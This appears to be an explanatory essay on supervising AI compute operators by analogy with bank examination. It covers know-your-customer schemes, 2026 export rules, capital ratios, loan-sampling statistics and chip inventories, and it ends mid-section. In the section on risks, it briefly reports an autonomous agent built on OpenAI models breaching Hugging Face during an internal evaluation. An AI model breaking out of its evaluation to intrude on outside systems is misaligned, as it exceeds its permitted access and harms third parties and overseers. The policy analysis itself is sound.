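# Can a compute operator's risks be examined like a bank's balance sheet?

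## Why compute operators are compared with banks

Bank supervisors are public officials who check that banks are sound and obey the law. In the United States, examiners can enter a bank, see its records and test them. Between visits, they work from the Call Report, a standardized financial report that every insured bank files each quarter, and monitor the capital ratio, which compares a bank's loss-absorbing funds with its assets, weighted by risk. Since 2023, several researchers have drawn on banking for ways to oversee artificial intelligence, and they have identified the companies that run large AI data centers as the closest equivalent to banks. Part of the appeal is that there are few such companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observes that far fewer companies can support the most advanced AI work than there are banks, and that each typically serves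 several AI developers, so a government could reach many developers through a few firms.

The comparison has an immediate problem, because a bank's main risks are its own loans, while the main danger an AI data center poses to other people comes from what runs on its machines. The bank chose its loans, holds the documents, and takes the loss when a borrower fails to pay. The data center's owner often did not write what runs on the machines and cannot read it. An examiner who asked for the file might find that another company holds it. How much of the bank examiner's method still applies depends on the kind of company and the risk being examined.

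### What an operator runs

A compute operator is a company that runs data centers full of AI chips to provide computing power ("compute") for itself or for customers. The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, which do simple arithmetic very fast and in parallel. A large data center houses tens of thousands of them. Heim and colleagues call such a company a compute provider. Their definition includes firms like Meta that mostly supply themselves, but excludes services that offer a ready-made model without access to the underlying hardware.

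A workload is a job that runs on the machines. The two kinds that matter most for AI are training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference uses the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' requests. Either can occupy a large cluster, a group of linked computers that work on a job together.

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second measures speed, as miles per hour does for distance. An H100 manages at most about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so one chip does at most about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, and a thousand chips do at most about 2.6 × 10^24 in thirty days. Real jobs fall short of the maximum because chips have to wait for data and for one another. Operators bill by the chip-hour,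 which is one accelerator available for one hour. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that operators can therefore work out a customer's total without looking at the customer's data.

### Who can see the work

When a laboratory trains its models on its own machines, the operator and the developer are one company. People inside it can see the code, the training data and the model's answers, but an outside examiner has only that company to ask. Governments already rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that such reports may not be reliable as the incentives to obscure the results grow. Checking customers doesn't help, because there are none. For that reason, Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not be able to escape oversight by classing its work as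 internal.

When a customer rents a whole cluster, the operator knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer ordered, for how long, and how the network connects them. It also has basic readings of how hard the hardware is working. Heim and colleagues think an operator could probably use this information to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate the FLOP consumed. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell what kind of data was used in training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Some operators also sell confidential computing, which prevents them from reading the memory where the job runs. The customer can see the whole job, so an examiner could question both parties and compare their accounts.

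The operator of a cloud shared by many tenants sees many accounts and bills, most of them too small to draw attention. The harder problem is identifying who is behind them. One organization may open several accounts, a tenant may sublet its chips, and a developer may split a project among several operators so that none of them sees all of it. Egan and Heim suggest that operators pool information to detect this, but note that antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

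### Four risks, one of them financial

Most of the proposals focus on the risk of harmful use, in which somebody uses the machines to build or run a system that does damage. Egan and Heim's examples include sophisticated automated cyberattacks, help for non-experts in designing biological weapons, persuasive faked media, and models that act in unexpected ways. The last of these can happen without a malicious customer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

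Another risk is theft, since a model's parameters are a file and anyone who copies it has the model. Operators look after locks, guards, firmware and the network, while customers look after passwords, staff and their own data, so carelessness by either can let a thief in. Heim and colleagues judge that the usual protections, if customers do their share, are likely good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against patient, well-funded ones. They also say that once many services depend on a few large models, an attack on the machines that run them could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. A good part of the risk of both theft and outage lies in the operator's own buildings and procedures, which an inspector can examine on site.

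The fourth risk is that the operator goes bankrupt. If it has borrowed to buy chips and put up buildings and its customers do not renew, its lenders lose money. This is the only one of the four that is an ordinary balance-sheet risk, and a bank examiner would know how to handle it. Bankruptcy can cause an outage if the machines are shut down, but an operator's finances are a poor guide to harmful use, because even a very profitable operator may be renting to someone who runs something dangerous.

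When a bank makes a bad loan, the loss appears in the bank's own accounts before it reaches anyone else, so a regulator can learn a great deal from those accounts. By contrast, a customer who rents a compute operator's cluster, trains a dangerous model and pays on time looks like an excellent customer in the operator's accounts. A lawsuit might eventually make the operator pay some of the cost, but only after the harm has happened.

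Anti-money-laundering supervision fits compute operators better than capital supervision does, because the victims of money laundering, like those of compute misuse, are outside the business. A launderer's deposits need not weaken the bank that accepts them. US law therefore requires banks to identify their customers, find out who owns or controls them, and watch for and report suspicious activity. The first detailed proposals for compute operators borrowed from these rules and not from capital requirements.

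### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Egan and Heim were responding to a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on renting because rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. An operator can see how much computing a tenant uses and can cut the tenant off at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be taken back.

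They proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme modelled on banks' checks. It would apply above a FLOP threshold, initially set at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. When a customer approached the threshold, the operator would identify the customer and its beneficial owners (broadly, people who control a company or own at least a quarter of it), keep records, watch for changes in use, and report to the government any customer that matched an official "high-risk" profile. They estimated that only a handful of models would have met the threshold at the time. They accepted that smaller models would fall below it, including some that already raised concerns about biochemical weapons.

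Egan and Heim acknowledge problems with the banking precedent. From 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers, who split up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer could split up a training project in the same way. The scheme's other weakness is that an operator can easily collect a customer's statement of what the chips are for, but Egan and Heim concede that the statement may be difficult to verify.

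Heim and colleagues went further the following year and gave operators four roles. As securers, operators protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they keep information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As verifiers, they confirm identities and compare what customers declared with what the machines did. As enforcers, they slow, limit or refuse service to those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues rated record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible with existing means, and telling training from inference at large scale as "likely feasible". They judged that operators could not check the details of a job, or shut off one particular dangerous model, without seeing the customer's code or data.

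In this arrangement the operator acts more like a deputy bank examiner than like the bank. It examines its customers and tells the government when something is wrong. This works tolerably well when operator and customer are unrelated and have different interests, but badly when they are the same company, in which case someone else has to examine the operator. In a footnote on security rules, Heim and colleagues mention chartering or registration as one way to gain leverage over operators. Their example is that a firm may not take federally insured deposits without a charter. They presented all this as a conceptual model to provoke debate and said it was not meant as a finished policy.

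### The law in December 2026

For a while the United States seemed to be building such a scheme. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to have cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule on this in January 2024. In September it proposed another, which would have required developers of the largest models and owners of the largest clusters to report to the government every quarter. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

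Export law revived the idea of checking customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule in the Federal Register that allowed certain chip sales to China only if, among other conditions, the buyer had rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires an exporter to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows the center will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries on a restricted list that includes China. An operator that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived also needs a license, and an operator that already had such customers has 90 days to get one.

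The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The threshold applies both to single data centers and to the combined total of networked ones. It equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

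The chip seller ends up doing some of the examiner's work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, to show it had no knowledge of a forbidden use, an exporter must get and keep records of the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve that before going ahead. The rule mostly depends on who the customer is, which an operator can find out. The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, which need no license. To rely on it, an operator has to know what its customer is running.

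The rule may not stand in its present form. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the rule's legal basis is open to argument. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. Congress may settle the matter. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers want to attach chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, and that one candidate text would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

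The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Renting out the machines does not make a company a provider. Other European laws do cover operators. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity lets national authorities inspect larger cloud and data-center companies on site, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act lets financial supervisors inspect technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. European officials can therefore examine an operator's security and continuity somewhat as they would a bank's, but these laws address theft and outages, not what a customer's model might do. In Malaysia, the trade minister said in November that data centers will have to declare their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

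American bills on dangerous models mostly address the companies that make or offer them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days. It covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing, so on its face it would miss a breach like the one at Hugging Face. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán would apply to operators directly, but it concerns the environment. It would require data centers above 50 megawatts to file a public report every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

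The National AI Charter Act borrows most directly from bank regulation. Representative Pramila Jayapal, who modelled it on the oversight of national banks, released it as a framework on 1 October 2026 and had not introduced it as a bill by late November. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. This would stop laboratories from running their own data centers and create a problem for Amazon, which both rents out computing power and develops models. But the framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*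 (2026) notes, so it is unclear whether a business that only rents out machines would need a charter.

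## How a bank's risk becomes a number an examiner can check

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank could take heavy losses and still repay its depositors. To find out, bankers and examiners reduce thousands of loans, each with its own risk of default, to one ratio. They do this in steps, and each step leaves records that an examiner can check against those from the previous step.

A hypothetical bank has $1,150 million of assets: $100 million in cash and Treasury bonds, $500 million in home mortgages and $550 million in loans to businesses. Depositors supplied $1,066 million of the funding. The other $84 million is capital, which in this simple case all belongs to the owners. If borrowers don't repay their loans, the owners bear the losses first, and depositors lose nothing until the capital runs out.

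### From a loan to a ratio

Suppose the bank lends $4 million to a company that makes kitchen cabinets. Its bookkeepers add $4 million to the bank's loans, which are an asset, and $4 million to the company's deposit account, which is a debt the bank owes the company. When the company pays a supplier who uses another bank, both the deposit and the bank's cash shrink. Under this system, called double-entry bookkeeping, every change to one figure requires a matching change to another, so assets always equal debts plus capital.

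At the end of the quarter, the bank files its Call Report. The cabinet maker's $4 million loan is reported only as part of the total for commercial and industrial loans. Other schedules show overdue loans, the market and book values of the bank's bonds, and the calculation of its capital. Banks of the same type fill in the same form under the same instructions, so a supervisor can compare one bank with others, or with its own past reports, without visiting it.

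The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Its handbook for examiners, the *RMS Manual of Examination Policies* (2024), explains that a bank that keeps booking interest on a defaulted loan overstates its assets, earnings and capital, which makes it look healthier than it is. The Call Report instructions therefore tell banks to stop booking interest once a payment is 90 days late, unless the loan is well secured and collection is under way. Consumer loans and mortgages on small residential properties are exempt from this rule, but they are still subject to scrutiny.

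The bank then multiplies each holding by its risk weight, a percentage that regulators assign to each class of asset according to how risky they think that class is.

| Asset | On the books | Risk weight | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and Treasury bonds | $100m | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $500m | 50% | $250m |
| Business loans | $550m | 100% | $550m |
| Total | $1,150m | | $800m |

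The invented bank has $84 million of capital and $800 million of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 10.5%. That is half a percentage point above the long-standing 10% minimum for a "well capitalized" bank. Such a bank must also meet minimums for three other ratios, which use narrower definitions of capital or leave out the risk weights.

The weights are crude. Loans to a thriving cabinet maker and to one near bankruptcy both count at 100%. Regulators can also change the ratio even if nothing about the borrowers changes. In March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed cutting the standard weight for business loans from 100% to 95%, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report* (2026). If that were the only change, the invented bank's risk-weighted assets would fall to $772.5 million and its ratio would rise to 10.9%. The other changes Gibson Dunn lists also concern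 the weights and what counts as capital.

Some small banks can skip the weights and compare capital with total assets instead. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, notes that the law reserves this option for banks with less than $10 billion in assets that also meet tests of their risk profile. A 2026 rule lowered the minimum for this simpler ratio from 9% to 8%, according to GAO's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). The invented bank's ratio is about 7.3%, so it must use the weights.

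### Reading the loan files

Every figure so far has come from the bank. The ratio is accurate only if the $550 million of business loans are worth that much, and an examiner checks this by opening loan files. A typical file holds the signed note, the borrower's financial statements, an appraisal of the collateral, the payment history, and letters between the bank and the borrower. The FDIC asks its examiners to find out the borrower's financial condition, the loan's purpose and terms, and where the money to repay it will come from. It also warns them that bankers sometimes keep sensitive letters separately.

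Examiners can also trace the money, which the FDIC calls one of their most valuable techniques and one they often ignore. They check that the $4 million reached the cabinet maker's account, then look at what the company did with it. If it went straight to a relative of the loan officer, the loan in the file never really existed. Examiners must also check a sample of recently paid-off loans and trace where the payments came from, because the bank may have funded a payoff with another loan, in which case it hasn't really been repaid.

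After reading the files, and after talking to the bank's loan officers about the doubtful ones, the examiners sort the problem loans into grades:

- A **Substandard** loan has a clear weakness in the borrower's finances or the collateral, and there is a real possibility that the bank will lose something if nobody fixes it.
- A **Doubtful** loan has the same weaknesses, to a degree that makes full repayment highly unlikely.
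- A **Loss** is a loan of so little value that the bank should stop carrying it as an asset, even if it may recover part of the money one day.

A milder label, Special Mention, marks loans that deserve watching but do not yet count as bad. Grades for consumer loans are mostly mechanical, because there are too many loans to review one by one. A consumer loan 90 days overdue becomes Substandard, and the bank must write it off at 120 or 180 days, depending on its type. These definitions come from the 2024 edition of the FDIC's manual. The agency updated the manual in August 2026, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026).

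Only the last grade, Loss, changes the ratio directly. The bank must promptly remove a Loss from its books, but the FDIC does not generally make it write off Doubtful loans. The bank may still have to set aside more money against future losses on Substandard and Doubtful loans.

Suppose the examiners grade as Loss $12 million of loans that the bank still carries at full value, and the bank writes them off. Its business loans fall to $538 million, and its capital, which absorbs the loss, falls to $72 million. Risk-weighted assets also fall by $12 million, to $788 million. The new ratio is 72/788, or 9.1%, so the bank is no longer well capitalized. In a real bank, taxes and money already set aside for losses would make the drop in capital smaller.

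The $12 million is only about 1% of the bank's loans. Even $4.4 million of unrecorded losses, or 0.4% of all loans, would have brought the ratio down to almost exactly the 10% line. Capital is a small part of a bank's balance sheet, so a small error in the value of the loans causes a large error in the ratio. This is one reason examiners read loan files even though the bank has already reported its figures. A bank's legal status can therefore depend on an examiner's opinion of two or three borrowers.

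### Choosing which files to open

Examiners cannot read everything, so they sample. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), part of the agency's examiner handbook, describes two ways to sample.

In judgmental sampling, examiners pick the items that look most likely to be wrong. In one of the OCC's examples, a bank is still counting interest on 100 commercial loans that show warning signs. The examiners check all four of the riskiest loans and ten from each of two larger, less alarming groups. They find mistakes in all four of the riskiest and in one of the other twenty. They may report that they found mistakes in five of the 24 loans they checked, but not that a fifth of all 100 are wrong, because they chose loans by risk and the 24 are not typical.

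Statistical sampling allows a claim about the whole group, at the price of leaving the choice to chance. The reasoning is short. If a share *p* of the loans is bad, a random draw gives a good loan with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* draws all give good loans is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one bad loan is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Examiners first choose a tolerance rate, the share of bad items that they want to rule out, and a confidence level *C*, such as 95%. Setting the expression equal to *C* and solving for the number of draws gives the OCC's formula for the sample size:

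*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives a sample size of 58.4, which the OCC rounds up to 59. If examiners draw 59 loans at random and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the loans are bad. A tolerance of 1% requires 299 loans at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%. The formula assumes a large portfolio but doesn't depend on its exact size, so 59 loans work as well for a portfolio of 20,000 as for one of 2,000.

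The OCC says the group should have about 100 items or more, and examiners must not change the tolerance or the confidence level after picking the sample. If they choose the items by judgment, the formula no longer applies, even if they take exactly 59. The OCC also tells examiners that, even after a clean sample, they cannot rule out some bad items unless they have tested every item.

Finding even a few problems greatly weakens the conclusion. In another of the OCC's examples, examiners draw 29 commercial real estate loans, enough to rule out a 10% rate of mistakes if all 29 are clean. Two of them have problems that the bank had missed. That is 7% of the sample, but the examiners can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than 20.16%.

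The formula suits faults that are fairly common and that an examiner will recognize. If one loan in a portfolio of 10,000 is fraudulent, 59 random draws have about a 0.6% chance of including it. Examiners would need 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects one loan in 1,000. If they spot only half of the bad loans they open, the chance that 59 draws reveal a 5% problem falls from 95% to about 78%. A bank examiner can accept these limits because a bank with a sound portfolio can survive one fraudulent loan of ordinary size, but a compute examiner worried about a single dangerous training run could not accept them so easily.

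Bank examiners rely heavily on judgment when they review business loans, and they measure their coverage with the loan penetration ratio. This is the dollar value of the business and farm loans they reviewed, including commercial real estate, divided by the dollar value of all such loans at the bank. If examiners read files on $165 million of the invented bank's $550 million of business loans, the ratio is 30%. The FDIC sets no minimum or maximum, and it tells examiners in its manual that reviewing the right types of loans matters more than the share they cover.

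The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Loan Sample Selection Methodology for Examinations* (2019) examined how loans were chosen for review in 16 bank examinations completed between 2013 and 2015. At 12 of the banks, examiners had set a cut-off for large loans, historically 2% to 3% of capital or 1% of assets. They reviewed every loan above the cut-off at five of these banks, more than 60% at four, and between 30% and 60% at three. At the other four banks, they reviewed between 21% and 41% of large loans.

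Examiners covered loans with a known problem far more thoroughly. They reviewed every loan more than 60 days overdue at 15 of the 16 banks, but only 17% of such loans at the other. They gave a full review, which means opening the file, to 89% of the loans on the banks' own watch lists, 93% of the loans restructured for struggling borrowers, and 49% of the loans to the banks' own directors, officers and main shareholders. Most of the loans to insiders that did not get a full review were small or low-risk consumer loans. In 4,764 examinations from 2015 to 2017, examiners reviewed a larger share of commercial loans as a bank's asset quality rating got worse.

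These figures describe how much work the examiners did. The inspector general's office did not interview the examiners or judge whether the loans they skipped mattered, and it dropped the evaluation after the staff working on it left. The figures do show how much the examiners relied on the bank's own records to choose which loans to review. The bank draws up the lists of watched, overdue and restructured loans, so an examiner who starts from them will be slow to find a loan that the bank has wrongly marked as good. For this reason, the OCC suggests looking for unrecognized bad loans by randomly sampling the loans that the bank has not marked as problems.

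### Why the method works for banks

Bank examiners rely on some features of banking that they did not create. One is that losses are measured in money. A farm loan and a hotel loan have little in common, but a $1 million loss on each adds up to $2 million, and both losses reduce the same capital. Without a common unit, examiners could list a bank's problems but could not add them up or compare the total with a limit.

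Double-entry books help because a false entry needs a matching entry. A loan officer who invents a borrower has to record where the $4 million went, and a bank that hides a loss has to keep an asset on its books that somebody may ask to see. The books can still be wrong, because bookkeeping checks that entries match, not what a loan is worth. The hypothetical bank's books balanced while it carried $12 million of worthless loans.

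Other people also hold records of the loan. The cabinet maker has its own copy of the loan agreement, its supplier has a record of the payment, and a county office may have registered the bank's claim on a building. Outside auditors can write to borrowers to ask whether they owe what the bank claims. A bank that wants to deceive an examiner about a loan may therefore need help from people whose interests differ from its own. Chip sellers and customers similarly keep records of a compute operator's purchases and bills, but there is often no such outside record of the content of a customer's job.

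The last feature is that a borrower who cannot pay will eventually miss a payment. The bank can delay this by lending more, but not forever. An examiner who graded the loan Substandard will therefore find out whether the grade was right, and researchers can compare thousands of old grades with what happened to the banks.

### How accurate examinations are

Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, studied how long an examination's findings stay useful. They tested whether the rating from a bank's last examination helped explain its next rating, after accounting for published financial data. On average, it stopped helping after a year and a half to three years.

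*Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used only the accounting data banks report, to see which better identified the banks that went on to fail. The model usually did better if the last examination was more than two quarters old.

The two results are consistent, because an old rating can be a worse guide than fresh accounts and still contain information that the accounts leave out. The comparison also somewhat understates the examiners' contribution. Banks write their reports knowing that examiners will check them, and examiners have already corrected some of the figures in the model, so off-site monitoring looks good partly because of on-site examination.

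Examiners also disagree. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how both rate the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed. So a bank's rating depends partly on who examines it, even with uniform definitions and a common handbook.

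Whether examinations make banks safer is a separate question from whether they predict failure. Some of the better evidence that they make banks safer comes from Rezende and Wu (2014), *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*. US law requires more frequent examinations above a certain size, so Rezende and Wu compared banks just above and just below that arbitrary limit, which should otherwise be much alike. They found that more frequent examinations reduced loan losses and overdue loans.

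Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent example of a misleading capital ratio. It failed in March 2023 with a ratio well above the required minimum. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. According to its annual report for 2022, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, and its total equity was about $16 billion. Both figures were public, but the accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its capital. The risk weights on the bonds were also low, because they reflect the chance that a borrower will not pay, which had hardly changed. When depositors, most of whose money was above the insured limit, panicked and withdrew it, the bank could no longer hold the bonds to maturity. The capital proposals of March 2026 would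 make more large banks count certain unrealized gains and losses in their capital, phased in over five years, Gibson Dunn reports. But the accounting line they would use generally leaves out bonds held to maturity, where most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses lay.

### Changes to US examinations in 2025 and 2026

Since late 2025, US regulators have been making examinations less frequent for some banks and narrowing what examiners may demand. In October 2025 the OCC dropped its fixed examination schedule for community banks. The law still required a full examination every 12 to 18 months, but examiners could now decide when to look at particular parts of the business, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Take Steps To Refocus Supervision*.

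Congress then allowed larger banks to be examined every 18 months instead of every 12. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, and the agencies put this into their rules in September 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026), the banks that qualify are low-risk, and supervisors will keep monitoring them off-site between visits. As many as 188 more banks may qualify, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*.

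A small bank must meet other conditions to be examined every 18 months instead of every year. Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) lists them for banks under the Federal Reserve, and they include good ratings, no outstanding enforcement order, and being well capitalized. The invented bank, with a capital ratio of 9.1%, is not well capitalized and would have to go back to yearly examinations. Hirtle and Lopez estimate that an examination's findings can stop being useful after as little as six quarters, the length of the 18-month cycle. By the end of the cycle, examiners therefore have to rely mostly on off-site figures, and Cole and Gunther's results suggest that these are good enough for predicting failure.

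The larger change limits when examiners can formally demand that a bank fix a weakness. Such a demand, called a "matter requiring attention", goes to the bank's board. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that allows these demands in only two situations, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out. Either the bank has broken a banking law, or it has departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to, or that could be expected to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore.

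The rule, which took effect on 2 November, also defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement orders. Some courts had relied on a 1966 definition that covered practices whose *possible* consequences included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new definition, a practice that has not yet caused material harm counts only if it is *likely* to do so.

Opponents of the rule argued that it would make examiners wait too long, because bad procedures and poor documents are early signs of financial trouble. In the rule's preamble, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC replied that the opponents had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. They cited Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. But in 2019 the FDIC's own inspector general had said that weak lending practices do not produce losses immediately,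 so examiners have to visit the bank and see whether its staff follow its policies.

The dispute matters for anyone who would apply the method to data centers. A bank examiner who ignores paperwork until money is at stake will still eventually see the losses, but a compute operator that fails to check its customers may never lose money. Under a standard like the one of August 2026, an examiner could therefore object only if the operator had also broken a specific law, similar to the money laundering laws that banks face.

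The Federal Reserve also told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to let processes and documentation distract them, in a memo sent to staff on 29 October 2025 and published in November. According to The Independent's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025), it was cutting its regulatory staff by about 30%, mostly by not replacing people who left. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had previously led its supervision, said the cuts would slow examiners down and make it harder for them to act before risks built up. The chief executive of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcomed the guidance and said banks are most resilient when examiners put material financial risks ahead of "check-the-box compliance exercises".

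Under the CAMELS system, examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In May 2026 the FFIEC, the council through which federal agencies coordinate examinations, proposed basing the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition (FFIEC, 2026). One change would end the special consideration that examiners give to management when they set the overall score, according to Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026).

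One commenter objected that the proposed change would replace examiners' forward-looking judgment with a lagging indicator, and another wanted technology to be its own component (Morgan Lewis, *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated*, 2026). On 4 December regulators announced final changes to a key bank rating system, which again give less weight to nonfinancial matters (Hill, *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*, 2026).

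The Fed is also changing who is responsible for examinations. In October 2026 its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced that it would organize supervision by five regions instead of its twelve Reserve Bank districts, with one accountable leader for each region. She linked the change to a preliminary independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. She said the old structure separated responsibility for supervision from the people who did it, and a growing number of committees delayed action, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

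## Counting the machines: what an examiner can verify on site

An accelerator is a physical object with a serial number. It sits in a particular rack and uses a lot of electricity. An examiner can inspect it directly, whereas a bank examiner can check a loan only through its documents and payments. Counting accelerators doesn't require reading any customer's data, so the job is much the same whether the operator rents out its machines or trains its own models on them.

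Auditors test a company's stock for existence, completeness and control, and all three tests also apply to chips. The examiner checks whether the listed machines are there (existence), whether the list leaves any out (completeness), and who owns the machines and who can use or move them (control).

### A Call Report for chips

The count starts from a list that the operator draws up, as a bank examination starts from the Call Report. An invented operator with one data center might file this:

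| Item | What the operator declares | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 H200s, in 1,250 servers of eight | Chip and server makers |
| Serial numbers | One for each server and each accelerator | The makers' sales and warranty departments |
| Location | Building, row and rack of every server | Shipping companies, for the address |
| Owner | 6,000 belong to the operator, which leases 4,000 from a finance company | The finance company |
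| Network | Fast links join all 1,250 servers in one cluster | Sellers of switches and cables |
| Power | A grid connection of 24 megawatts (MW) | The electric utility |

An examiner should also check the network, because it limits what the machines can do together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest wiring chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. Such a group could still answer users' text requests, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. An examiner could check the wiring from the cables and switches, without access to anyone's code.

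The form's instructions would also have to specify whether to include machines still in their boxes. An operator can have good reasons to store servers, such as an unfinished building, but a stored server is much harder to test than a running one.

### The validated end-user program

The closest equivalent in the United States is the validated end user program in export law. The Commerce Department vets a foreign company in advance so that it can receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. The department extended the program to data centers in a rule in the Federal Register (2024) and expected only about ten applications. Applicants must submit a list of current and potential customers, their security and network plans, and how much computing power their various uses need. The department also considers whether the host government has given assurances about safe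 use.

Under the US validated end-user rule, an approved operator may use the chips only in its own authorized data centers. Every six months it must report its inventory of the controlled items it has received, when they arrived and who received them, how it is using the computing power, and who its customers are. It must also let US officials review these records on site. In 2024 Heim and colleagues complained that neither President Biden's executive order nor the EU's draft AI Act had worked out a practical way to make spot checks, such as randomized inspections. The validated end-user rule gives officials a right of entry but doesn't require them to choose sites or machines at random.

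In January 2025 the department added more detailed requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. The guidelines require a full count of advanced chips at each facility every February and August, including chips that the operator has lost, damaged, moved or resold. Operators must inspect and count each shipment on arrival, report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days, and keep their records for five years. An accredited outside assessor must certify their security every year.

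The guidelines were part of a worldwide chip-export rule that the department said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Both the guidelines and the program itself were still in the published regulations in August 2026. According to the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in May 2026, officials may still review records of past shipments after the license requirement for a chip has ended.

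Neither set of reporting requirements includes serial numbers. Without serial numbers, an examiner can confirm that a building holds 10,000 H200s but not that they are the same 10,000 as last time. An operator with two sites could move servers from one to the other between inspections and have them counted twice.

### Are the listed machines there?

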